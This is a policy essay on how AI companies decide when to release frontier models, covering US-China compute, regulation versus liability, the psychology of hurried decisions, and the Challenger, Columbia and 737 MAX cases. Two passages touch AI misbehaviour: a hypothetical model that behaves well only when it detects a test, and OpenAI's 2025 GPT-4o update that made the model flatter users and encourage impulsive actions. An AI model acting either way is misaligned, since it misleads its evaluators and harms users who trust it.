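Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage is its computing power, about nine times China's. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this advantage makes the American company's research only about 1.9 times as fast when both sides have equally capable models, because adding computers doesn't speed up every experiment. The United States could therefore use some of its lead to work on safety and still match China's pace with a fraction of its computers. It could also run about nine times as many AI workers. A steadier pace might even save time by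 preventing accidents, which had set OpenAI back by weeks or months.

Parrack's argument assumes that the United States keeps this advantage. He considers a scenario in which China pools its computing power and American companies cannot. Each American company would then have less than a 3.5-to-1 advantage over the combined Chinese effort. He also considers a failure of export controls.

Those controls tightened on 19 November, when a US rule began to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cited unnamed people who said Z.ai's next flagship model was late, partly because of better safeguards against distillation. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, expected the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing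 power. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimated that the gap could reach nine months.

These reports suggest that the United States can protect its lead by means other than speed, but the effect may not last. Officials will consider, case by case, data centres' requests to keep serving Chinese customers, and Chinese developers are working with Huawei to train models on its chips. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. If they can, Parrack's argument will weaken.

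### Large companies and official power

In August Sacks called proposals for government testing a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for their long queues. He said models would wait in line for tests and "China's gonna win if we do this", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). His complaint applies to any rule that makes a model wait for official approval, though a fixed waiting period would create no queue because it needs no examiner.

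Sacks also accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to protect themselves from competition. A large company can pay for lawyers and testers and sell its older models while a new one waits for release, but a start-up with only one model would have nothing to sell. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that on 30 November Sacks criticised a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs, the number of calculations used in training. Leading models use about 100 times as many, so the threshold would also apply to smaller developers.

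Congress could raise the threshold, but that would not satisfy Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil. He argues that if rules apply only to the richest companies, those companies will write them and keep others out. Opponents of regulation have financial interests too. 80,000 Hours cites a *New York Times* finding that Sacks held stakes in 449 AI-related companies while he shaped AI policy. Sacks says ethics officials approved his position.

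Le Pogam also objects that Amodei wrote at length about controlling AI but said nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. That is too harsh, since Amodei asked for a defined administrative process, but a process restrains only officials who follow it. Trump has boasted of "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. He also said his administration had kept Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Only control AI needs is high IQ President’*. The Pentagon had tried to classify Anthropic's models as a security risk. If a president had the power to block releases, he could use it to punish a company in a dispute like this.

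The government suspended Fable 5 in June under existing export law, and it would keep that power if Congress rejected Amodei's proposal. Congress could reduce the danger of officials misusing the power by requiring them to publish their reasons and allowing companies to appeal, but only if officials could not use export controls to avoid these requirements.

### Liability instead of approval

Sacks thinks companies already have good reasons to be careful. In a post quoted by The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*, he wrote that they face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. Customers also avoid models that behave unpredictably, so he considered it good business to give up some power for reliability. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that alignment could become "the gating factor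 for scaling" as his company approached the frontier, which would amount to a voluntary conditional hold.

Liability has advantages over a waiting period. Lawmakers don't have to guess how many days of delay a model requires, and a careful company doesn't have to wait as long as a careless one. The company decides when to release the model, using its own knowledge of the risks, and pays damages if it is wrong.

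The European Union is strengthening this incentive. Constantin reports that from 9 December 2026 it will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person will not have to prove the maker was careless. But the EU also has a code of practice on testing frontier models, so it does not rely on liability alone.

Liability works poorly for the largest harms because a company cannot pay more than it has, and because nobody would be left to sue after the kind of catastrophe in Bostrom's model. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $10 billion, so it has too little reason to prevent the accident.

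Product liability may also not cover harm from models that are not products, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The victim of such an attack might sue for negligence instead, but would first have to find out who was responsible, and Hugging Face did not know this at first.

Required testing could make liability more effective. Test results would show a court what a company knew before releasing a model, and the threat of a lawsuit would give the company a reason to fix faults the tests revealed. Amodei's November outline would keep both testing and liability, so Sacks's objection to an approval process that replaces liability does not apply to it.

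### Where the four positions part

The case for a fixed waiting period is strongest if time pressure makes executives judge risks badly. If they judge risks just as well in a hurry, the law has little to correct, and Sacks's advice to leave the timing to them looks better. Even if pressure does harm their judgement, extra time may not help, because a company could make its decision on the first day and spend the rest of the 60 days defending it.

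The value of a delay also depends on what people can learn during it. A conditional hold requires tests that can tell a safe model from a dangerous one, while supporters of staged release expect early users to find problems that the tests miss. Any of these arrangements could fail if enough pressure from rivals, investors and the public leads companies to get around the rules or officials to relax them.

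## How time pressure and stress affect individual judgement

Executives who decide on a release in a hurry may also be anxious and short of sleep. These conditions often occur together, but they affect judgement differently, and a legal waiting period would not relieve all of them.

Time pressure is the need to decide sooner than one would choose, because of a deadline or the drawbacks of waiting. Stress is the mind and body's reaction to a demand or threat, and people can feel it even when they have all the time they want. Fatigue is the decline in performance that follows long effort. A waiting period removes the deadline, but an executive who fears a lawsuit may fear it just as much after the wait. A tired team mainly needs rest, which a company can provide without delaying the launch more than a few days.

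### How accuracy grows with time

Psychologists use the drift-diffusion model to explain why hurried decisions tend to be less accurate. For example, an executive might be choosing whether to release an AI system or hold it back, where one option is right. She begins undecided and receives a stream of evidence. On average the evidence moves her towards the right option at a rate v, but random noise of size s pushes her back and forth. She decides when the running total of evidence reaches a bound, either a for the right option or −a for the wrong one. The value of a is large if she is careful and waits for strong evidence, and smaller if she is in a hurry and settles for less.

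Two formulas give the probability that she chooses correctly and the average time she takes:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²)

Here exp is the exponential function, and tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. When v is zero, the mean time becomes a²/s². With s = 1, the formulas give these results for useful evidence (v = 0.5) and for evidence that carries no information (v = 0):

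| Bound a | Accuracy, v = 0.5 | Mean time, v = 0.5 | Accuracy, v = 0 | Mean time, v = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.9 | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 3.0 | 50% | 4 |
| 4 | 98% | 7.7 | 50% | 16 |

With useful evidence, extra time helps less and less. The first 0.9 units of time raise the chance of a correct decision from 50% (chance) to 73%, the next 2.1 units add 15 percentage points, and the next 4.7 units add only 10. If the evidence is worthless, the most careful executive takes 16 units of time and is still right in only 50% of cases.

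Better evidence can help more than waiting longer, because it makes decisions both faster and more accurate. If v doubles to 1 while the bound stays at 2, accuracy rises from 88% to 98% and the average time falls from 3.0 to 1.9. When the evidence is misleading, waiting for more of it lowers accuracy. Suppose an AI system behaves well only because it detects that it is in a test, so that v is −0.5. Raising the bound from 1 to 4 then lowers accuracy from 27% to 2%, because more test results make the executive more confident in the wrong answer.

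The formulas simplify real release decisions, in which test results come in batches, a company has more than two options, and it can get evidence faster by hiring more testers. The units of time are also arbitrary, so a legislature could not use the formulas to choose a number of days. But they do show that a supporter of delay has to establish that executives would otherwise decide too early and that useful evidence would keep arriving while they waited.

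### Choosing against the clock

People with too little time also change their method of choosing. In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) first simulated ten methods on a computer. The most thorough one rates every option on every attribute, weights each rating by the attribute's importance, and picks the option with the highest total. A shortcut called elimination by aspects starts with the most important attribute, discards every option that falls below a cutoff, and moves on to the next attribute until one option remains.

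Accuracy was scored from 0 for random choice to 1 for the thorough method with unlimited time. Under a severe time limit, the thorough method fell to roughly 0.2 in one of the four simulated settings. Elimination by aspects fell only from 0.69 to 0.56 on average, and it was the most accurate method in three of the four settings. The thorough method did badly because it often ran out of time before it had looked at every option, and examining only some options fully was usually less accurate than looking quickly at all of them.

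They then tested 16 students at Duke University on 40 problems each. In every problem, the student chose among four gambles that could pay up to $9.99. Boxes on a screen hid the probabilities and payoffs, and the computer recorded which boxes the student opened and for how long. The student had 15 seconds for half the problems and unlimited time for the others.

| Average per problem | No time limit | 15 seconds |
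|---|---|---|
| Boxes opened | 35.0 | 16.7 |
| Total time looking at boxes | 25.7 seconds | 8.1 seconds |
| Time per box | 0.67 seconds | 0.49 seconds |
| Share of time on the most likely outcome | 37% | 40% |
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.48 |

The students worked faster, looked at less information and concentrated slightly more on what mattered most. They also shifted slightly towards comparing all the gambles on one attribute at a time, in line with the simulation's results, but this shift was only borderline statistically significant.

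Almost all of the loss of accuracy came in the first half of the session. By the second half, the students did about as well with 15 seconds as with unlimited time. They needed only about ten hurried problems to adapt. An AI company that produced a new frontier model every three or four months would take about three years to make ten release decisions, each about a different model.

The simulation also suggests that, under time pressure, it is a mistake to examine a few options in detail and ignore the rest. A hurried executive might examine only two plans, launching on schedule and cancelling the launch, and never consider releasing the model without its most dangerous functions. Listing all the options takes very little time.

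Release decisions seldom have a strict deadline. More often, each week of waiting loses sales or lets a rival catch up. *When time is money* describes two experiments with this kind of pressure, in which people generally adapted well. However, they had a lower expected payoff when told to aim for accuracy than when told to save effort, presumably because they kept thinking while the reward shrank. A company that demanded near-certainty before every launch could make the same mistake. But in the experiments the person choosing bore the whole loss from a bad choice, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the company.

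Time pressure might also change how much risk people accept. In two experiments reported in *Tempus fugit*, Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2013) found that time pressure had no effect when people could only gain money, but made them more cautious when they could only lose it. When a gamble could bring either a gain or a loss, time pressure made people both more averse to losses and more eager for gains, depending on how the experimenters presented it. Kocher and colleagues suggest that people in a hurry care a lot about their overall chance of breaking even.

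How a choice is presented could matter in a company too. One executive may see a launch as extra revenue and another as the only way to avoid losing customers to a rival. A deadline might affect them differently even if they had read the same test results. These experiments are therefore not enough to predict that a hurried executive will take more risk.

### Stress without a deadline

Stress can lead people to decide hastily even when they have no deadline. In a 1987 experiment, 101 undergraduates solved decision problems on a computer with no time limit. Some faced a stressor they could control, others faced one they could not, and the rest faced none. Control over the stressor made no difference. Both stressed groups were more likely than the unstressed group to answer before considering all the alternatives, and they searched the alternatives less systematically. How students searched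 was also related to whether they answered correctly.

This finding weakens the case for a waiting period as a remedy for stress. The students had as much time as they wanted but did not use it well. An anxious management team with 60 days could likewise settle on the first plan that seemed acceptable. Requiring the team to compare several written alternatives would address this problem more directly.

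Stress may have this effect because it makes it harder to keep several things in mind. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (2016), a meta-analysis of earlier studies, found that stress impaired working memory, which holds information while a person uses it, and cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between tasks or ways of thinking. An executive needs both to weigh test results, legal advice and a rival's plans.

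The evidence on stress and risk-taking is less consistent. Starcke and Brand's 2016 meta-analysis covered 32 laboratory studies in which researchers put people under stress and then measured their decisions. Overall, stressed people made riskier choices. But in *Making decisions immediately post-stress*, participants gambled less after stress when choosing between a certain win and a gamble with a 10%, 25% or 50% chance of winning. The safe choice also took less thought, so stress may have pushed people towards it because it was easier.

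*Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions* lists further contradictory findings. In some experiments, stressed men took more risks and stressed women took fewer. In another, stressed men became more cautious. Several found no difference between the sexes. Researchers have also studied whether stress makes people prefer money now to more money later, which would matter to a company tempted by immediate sales. A meta-analysis of 11 studies found no overall effect, but its margin of error was too wide to rule out a moderate one.

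Fear has a more consistent effect. Across 68 groups with 9,544 participants, frightened or anxious people tended to take fewer risks and to judge risks as higher. The average correlation was 0.22, which is small to moderate, and it varied a lot between studies. This suggests that executives may become more cautious in the weeks after an accident. An executive who fears a competitor more than an accident might react differently, but the laboratory studies did not test competing fears.

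People also respond differently to the same demand. Psychologists call it a challenge when someone believes she can cope with it, and a threat when she believes she cannot. According to *Decisions Under Distress*, people who feel challenged tend to approach the situation, while people who feel threatened tend to withdraw from it. A confident company and a frightened one could therefore make opposite decisions about releasing similar models.

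Most of these experiments use lotteries with known probabilities, whereas nobody knows the probability that a new model will cause a disaster. Economists call the first situation risk and the second ambiguity. *Acute stress affects risk taking but not ambiguity aversion* (Buckert, Schwieren and colleagues, 2014) tested 75 healthy young people, 55 of them under stress, in both situations. Stress changed how people handled known odds but not their dislike of unknown ones. If that result holds more widely, the studies of risk-taking apply to release decisions even less than they seem to.

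The participants also differ from the people who run AI companies. *Risk time pressure and selection effects* notes that researchers can identify the effect of time pressure by assigning people to it at random. Executives, however, chose demanding jobs. They may cope with pressure better than students, or they may have become too used to it to notice when it affects them.

For her master's thesis, *Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress*, Tait (1986) collected questionnaires from executives at 263 medium-sized manufacturers that had opened or expanded a plant in the previous five years or planned to do so. She tested the theory that people gather and weigh information most carefully under moderate stress. Only one of her four measures, the number of alternatives considered, fitted the theory, and the relationship was weak. The executives reported their own behaviour, so they may have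 remembered a more orderly process than the real one. Still, the thesis gives little reason to think that a company could improve its release decisions by finding the right amount of stress.

### Experts who decide quickly

Some people make good decisions in seconds. Gary Klein and his colleagues found that the commanders of firefighting companies they studied usually thought of only one option under pressure, rather than comparing two as the researchers had expected. The commanders recognised the kind of fire they were facing, imagined carrying out the plan that came to mind and acted if it seemed likely to work. If they saw a problem, they changed the plan, and they turned to another only if they could not fix the first. They could do this because they had more than ten years of experience.

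Klein later worked with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong. Although they had expected to disagree, they concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) that people can develop reliable intuition when two conditions are met. The situation must contain cues that predict what will happen, and the person must have had enough practice, with rapid and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

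Nurses in newborn intensive care met these conditions. They could spot dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. Experts who made long-term political forecasts did not meet the conditions, and they were no more accurate than untrained newspaper readers. The forecasters could still feel sure of themselves, because people cannot reliably tell a skilled intuition from a hunch by how confident they feel.

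Chess satisfies both conditions unusually well. The rules never change, a bad move soon has consequences, and a master has spent about 10,000 hours learning to recognise positions. Yet two studies of strong players seem to conflict on whether thinking for longer helps.

*The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making* (Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues, 2012) gave expert chess players complex positions and varied how long they could think before choosing a move. The players chose better moves when they had more time, so even experts gained from checking their first idea. *Is the power of intuition overrated* (eSchool News, 2012) presented the study as evidence against popular books that advise people to trust their instincts.

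Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, found that faster moves tended to be better in professional chess. They analysed 80,359 moves from 1,592 games, leaving out each player's first 15 moves because players memorise openings. All the players were of roughly grandmaster strength and had at least two hours for a game. A chess program much stronger than any human identified the best move in every position. Each extra minute spent on a move was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point drop in the chance of finding the best one. Adjusting for the difficulty of the position and the time left on the clock reduced the drop to 1.6 points.

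The studies can both be right because Moxley's group controlled how long people thought, while the professionals chose for themselves, moving quickly when the answer was obvious and slowly when it was not. The drift-diffusion formulas reproduce this pattern. Suppose a player uses a bound of 2 for both an easy position with v = 1 and a hard one with v = 0.25. She gets the easy one right 98% of the time in 1.9 units and the hard one right 73% of the time in 3.7 units, so her faster decisions are more accurate. Yet if she doubles her bound on the hard position, her accuracy there rises to 88% and her decision time to 12.2 units.

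The professional games also provide some evidence that time pressure itself worsens play. Players made slightly better moves when they had more time left on the clock, even when they spent the same amount of time on the move. Ten extra minutes on the clock was associated with a 0.6 percentage point higher chance of finding the best move. Sunde and colleagues suggest that players with more time left may feel less stress or have less to keep in mind. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because the study compared moves at the same stage of the game.

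They also concluded that thinking longer is not enough in a complex position, where experience matters more. That conclusion is shaky, because the effects of complexity and uncertainty on the value of long thought changed direction when they measured how much a move worsened the player's position, rather than just whether it was the best move.

Skill affects how much people can rely on their first impressions. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition* (2022) found that weaker players had more trouble with short-term tactics than with long-term strategy, especially under time pressure. In a later replication with players slightly below the top level, the first move that came to mind was not clearly better than the ones they thought of afterwards.

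For an AI company, the chess evidence implies that a long argument about a release often means the decision is hard. A grandmaster can move quickly after seeing the answer, but executives who cut such an argument short would probably be deciding before they had seen it.

### Whether release decisions build skill

Release decisions meet few of the conditions for reliable intuition. They are rare, and each new model can behave in ways no earlier one did. Feedback can also be slow. For example, Anthropic took three months to notice its models' first intrusion. Larrick and Feiler also say, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, that experience produces expertise only if the task is predictable and feedback is immediate and accurate.

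The feedback is also ambiguous. If a company holds a model back, nobody learns what would have happened if customers had used it as it was. If the company releases the model and nothing goes wrong, the decision may have been sound or lucky. If every launch carried a 5% chance of a serious accident, a company would still have about a 60% chance of getting through ten launches without one. Its executives could then wrongly believe they were good at judging risk, which Kahneman and Klein call an illusion of skill.

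Expertise in one part of a job can make this worse. Auditors, for example, are often good at checking accounts but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. An AI executive may have excellent instincts about what customers will buy, because they see sales figures every week, and may be just as confident when judging whether a model is dangerous.

Security staff who handle monitoring alerts are in a better position to learn, because they see many alerts and can often find out within hours whether one was real. They may come to recognise trouble quickly, as a fire commander does. OpenAI also has a 30-minute rule for the most serious alerts that makes stopping the default, so a person who is stressed or unsure doesn't have to find the right answer in time.

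A fixed rule might also replace judgement in release decisions. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared experts' judgements with mechanical rules such as statistical formulas, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The rules did better in 63 comparisons and the experts in 8, with no real difference in the other 65. Rules have the greatest advantage when cues are only weakly predictive, because they treat similar cases alike while people are inconsistent.

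This only partly supports numerical limits on AI development, because a good statistical rule requires many similar past cases, a reliable measure of success and conditions that will not soon change. Frontier models meet none of these requirements. A legislature could make companies follow a 60-day rule consistently, but it would not have hundreds of earlier releases with which to check whether 60 was the right number.

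Companies can improve their judgement with a premortem, an exercise that Kahneman and Klein recommend and that takes almost no time. A team describes its plan and then imagines that the plan has ended in disaster. Each person spends two minutes writing down reasons for the failure, and everyone reads them out, starting with the leader. People find more faults in a plan when they assume it has already failed, and the exercise also draws out doubts that people tend to keep to themselves as an organisation commits to a plan. A company could hold a premortem on the morning of a release decision, but it would be useful only if executives were still willing to postpone the launch.

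## How organisations decide after a warning or a near miss

People inside the responsible organisations had noticed a danger before the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia and the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, but the flights went ahead. Official investigators later questioned those people and collected their documents, so outsiders know far more about these decisions than about any AI company's. But the investigators knew the outcomes, which can make a warning look clearer than it did at the time.

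### The night before Challenger's launch

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's solid rocket boosters. On 27 January 1986 NASA postponed Challenger's launch by a day because of crosswinds. That afternoon engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the forecast for the new launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). No shuttle had flown with O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident.

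The engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joints quickly. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had found much more soot beyond the first O-ring after the 53°F flight than after a flight at 75°F (24°C), a sign that more hot gas had leaked past the ring. But some gas had leaked on the warm flight too. When someone on that evening's conference call asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, he could not. He had been trying since October to get the measurements he needed.

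Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy, of the NASA centre that managed the boosters, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch over Thiokol's objection. His colleague Lawrence Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April.

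Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision and recommended a launch at about 11 pm. The next day Challenger exploded 73 seconds into its flight with seven people aboard, as Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* recounts.

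NASA normally expected a contractor to show that its equipment was ready to fly, but Boisjoly testified that this time the engineers had to prove beyond doubt that it was not. Lund realised only days later that the roles had switched. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he told the commission. Nobody could have proved it, because damaged seals had held on earlier flights. A 10% chance of disaster would be far too high for a launch, yet engineers who predicted disaster at those odds would usually be wrong.

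A strict safety case keeps the burden of proof on those who want to release the system. If Rodriguez's account of the GPT-6 Astra release is right, OpenAI instead expected those with concerns to prove that the release was unsafe, as Thiokol's managers did with their engineers the night before the Challenger launch.

The managers remembered the evening differently. Lund and the senior vice president, Jerald Mason, described a rational, unemotional discussion, and Mason said NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. Some evidence also supported their position, including tests in which O-rings still sealed with large pieces cut out of them. When a NASA manager asked at the end of the call whether anyone disagreed, nobody answered. The commission nevertheless concluded that Thiokol had changed its recommendation at NASA's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer".

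The people who made the final launch decision never heard about the argument. At about 11:30 pm Mulloy joined a call with the manager of the shuttle programme to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters, but he did not mention the seals. He considered that question settled at his own level. The launch director later testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F limit. NASA could have told him in a few minutes, without any waiting period.

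### Vaughan's rival explanation

In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published ten years after the accident, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA's gradual acceptance of deviations from the design explains more of the decision to launch than deadline pressure does. She called this process the "normalization of deviance".

Much of the commission's evidence supports her. The design did not allow for any damage to the O-rings, but the Presidential Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol managers first failed to recognise the fault in the joint, then failed to fix it and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. In 1985, after one primary seal had failed, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. NASA's booster managers did not classify O-ring damage as an anomaly, so it never entered the system for tracking anomalies. Even Boisjoly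 had a rationale for continuing to fly in normal weather. Managers had accepted damaged seals for years, so an engineer who wanted to stop because of the temperature did seem to them to be changing the rules.

Pressure still mattered, as Mulloy's remark about April suggests. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, thought the two causes were connected. When engineers cannot keep up with a launch schedule, he wrote, people subtly alter the safety criteria, often with apparently logical arguments, so that flights can still launch on time. A schedule can therefore weaken an organisation's standards over several years, even if nobody feels hurried on the night of the decision.

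A sixty-day waiting period would have given Boisjoly time to get his measurements. But managers who had come to accept damaged seals might have judged the new data by the same relaxed standard.

### Columbia and the date of 19 February 2004

NASA lost Columbia in 2003 after a piece of insulating foam from the external fuel tank struck its left wing during launch. The shuttle broke up on its return 16 days later, killing all seven astronauts. NASA's original requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris, yet debris had damaged the shuttle on every flight. Some of the largest pieces of foam came from the left bipod ramp, which covered part of the attachment between shuttle and tank. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces how NASA treated each known loss from that spot:

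| Flight | NASA's response |
|---|---|
| June 1983 | Logged an anomaly; repaired the shuttle but not the cause |
| January 1990 | Logged an anomaly; made vent holes in nearby foam |
| June 1992 | Logged anomalies; one office accepted the risk, another saw no safety issue |
| October 1992 and March 1994 | Did not notice the loss |
| October 2002 | Assigned an "action" instead of logging an anomaly |
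| January 2003 (Columbia) | Logged an anomaly after the accident |

Before the next launch, NASA had to resolve any problem labelled an anomaly or show that it did not threaten the shuttle, while a problem labelled an action could wait. After the October 2002 flight, NASA's photo analysts recommended logging an anomaly. Managers refused, which they had never done before for a known loss of this kind. They asked instead for a report on the cause by December, after the next launch, and later moved the deadline to after Columbia's flight.

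An anomaly could have delayed that next launch, which had to bring a crew home from the International Space Station before they exceeded a 180-day limit. A delay would also have endangered NASA's target of launching Node 2, a section of the station, on 19 February 2004. NASA was trying to convince the White House and Congress that it could keep to a budget and a schedule. The date had been realistic when planners chose it in 2001, but by late 2002 NASA needed to prepare and launch ten flights in less than 16 months, with no spare days left in the schedule. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. Columbia's last flight was not to the station, but NASA planned to convert the shuttle for station missions as soon as it returned.

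The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the date an "artificial requirement". *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) quotes the board's chairman, Harold Gehman, as saying that every manager denied there had been schedule pressure, while ordinary workers all reported a lot of it. The board found the workers more convincing, though it concluded only that the date "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the foam. An AI executive might just as sincerely deny that a launch date had affected a safety decision, so an outside evaluator should also ask the people who run the tests.

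A company that writes its own safety rules could relabel a problem in the same way. If a "Critical" rating requires burdensome safeguards during development, managers under pressure have a reason to decide that a model falls just short of it. A conditional hold is more reliable when the person who assigns the rating has no launch date to meet.

### Treating a near miss as proof of safety

At the review before the next flight, managers learned that lost foam had not yet caused dangerous damage in 112 flights. A slide described the tank as safe to fly with no added risk. NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that foam would not come off the same area again. The board later found that foam had come off that area on about 10% of flights. The office had left out three known losses and had not allowed for flights without usable pictures.

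Luck could also explain why the earlier foam losses were harmless. Suppose each loss of foam from the bipod ramp had a 1-in-7 chance of destroying a shuttle. Six losses in a row would still be harmless about 40% of the time, so the six before Columbia's last flight were weak evidence that the seventh would be harmless too. Managers could have learned more by asking why nothing had gone wrong.

In December 1988, for example, debris knocked a heat-resistant tile off the shuttle Atlantis. The tile covered a thick aluminium plate. The mission's commander told the board that without the plate, the heat of re-entry might have burned through. NASA could count the flight as a success only because the debris happened to hit that spot.

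NASA's caution also declined over time. The Atlantis flight took place less than three years after the loss of Challenger, and controllers had the crew inspect the shuttle on the second day. Staff discovered the strike on Columbia on its second day too, but managers decided against having the crew inspect the shuttle and against requesting pictures of it in orbit. Columbia lacked the robotic arm that had held Atlantis's camera, but that does not explain why managers refused the pictures. Two flights cannot establish a pattern, but they fit the idea that attention to safety rises after a disaster and fades as later missions succeed.

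If the same is true of AI companies, their caution in the months after the Hugging Face incident is a poor guide to how they will act after two quiet years. A legal rule could outlast the alarm that produced it, but it would need inspectors who did not relax along with the companies. Fading attention is also a reason to investigate small incidents promptly, before a company gets used to them.

### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

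In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people aboard. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 (figures from JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). A flight-control system called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, played a key role in both crashes.

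On 7 November, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded to the first crash with a directive on how pilots should handle an unexpected nose-down movement. The directive did not mention MCAS (Aerospace America, 2019). The FAA completed a statistical risk assessment on 3 December, according to FlightGlobal. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reported that the assessment projected up to 15 more fatal accidents over the aircraft model's service life if the fault went uncorrected. The FAA also concluded that 99 out of 100 crews could follow the directive and react within 10 seconds.

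The 737 MAX kept flying after the Lion Air crash. The FAA later said it had used its risk assessment to validate its decision to warn pilots, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019). In February 2019, the FAA's head of aviation safety told members of Congress that the crash was a "one off" and blamed the pilots. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, following another risk assessment.

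Officials could have found the short-term risk tolerable even with a projection of 15 accidents. If the accidents were spread evenly over a 30-year service life, one would occur every two years, and the chance of at least one in the 97 days between the assessment and the second crash would be about 12%. The implied risk was probably lower, because airlines had only some of the aircraft they would eventually own. But even a few per cent is a high risk to accept for keeping one model of aircraft in service for three months.

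The assumption about pilots was also doubtful. In a simulator test in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and described the result as "catastrophic". The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* found that Boeing had not told the FAA. Boeing had a financial reason to believe that pilots needed little preparation, because it wanted to sell the MAX as requiring no new simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots could not switch freely between the MAX and the older model.

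The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, so its criticism had a political side. But outside experts also found weaknesses in the FAA's methods. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* describes a National Academies review that recommended broad improvements.

The FAA had more than three months to reconsider, so lack of time does not explain its decision. Passengers bore the risk during those months. An AI company can make a similar mistake if it learns of a fault in a model already on the market and responds by delaying the next model. The delay may improve the next model, but customers keep using the faulty one in the meantime.

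### Threat rigidity and groupthink

The threat-rigidity thesis in management research holds that a threatened organisation considers less information, gives control to fewer people and falls back on familiar responses. Thiokol's private discussion fits it well. A major customer was unhappy, four managers took the decision away from the engineers, and they returned to the company's old reasons for flying. The thesis fits Columbia less well, because NASA's managers did not see the foam as a threat, though they may have seen missing the Node 2 date as one.

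Falling back on a familiar response can be safe if people have practised the right one. Even in a panic, a team that regularly rehearsed stopping a training run by hand would probably do it faster than OpenAI's staff did on 20 September 2026.

Writers on Challenger have also blamed groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group to suppress doubts to preserve agreement. The silence at the end of the conference call supports this explanation. But Boisjoly had already argued openly with his managers, and Thiokol's representative at the launch site went on arguing with NASA while the managers conferred. The managers knew about their engineers' objections when they overruled them.

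Columbia provides somewhat better evidence. Linda Ham, who later chaired Columbia's mission management team, attended the review at which managers accepted the rationale for flying despite the foam loss. She did not question it then, but during the mission she wrote that it "was lousy then and still is". It is unclear whether she kept quiet to preserve agreement, because of the schedule, or because foam no longer worried anyone.

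Groupthink therefore explains only part of what happened. A premortem might have brought out doubts like Ham's before the launch, but Boisjoly had already stated his. He needed either the authority to stop the launch or a way to reach someone who had it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI faced a milder version of Boisjoly's problem in April 2025, when some of its testers had doubts they could not measure about a planned update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. By OpenAI's count, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

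OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's increased sycophancy to several adjustments that had each looked useful alone. One rewarded the model in training for responses that users had given a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI believes the adjustments together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

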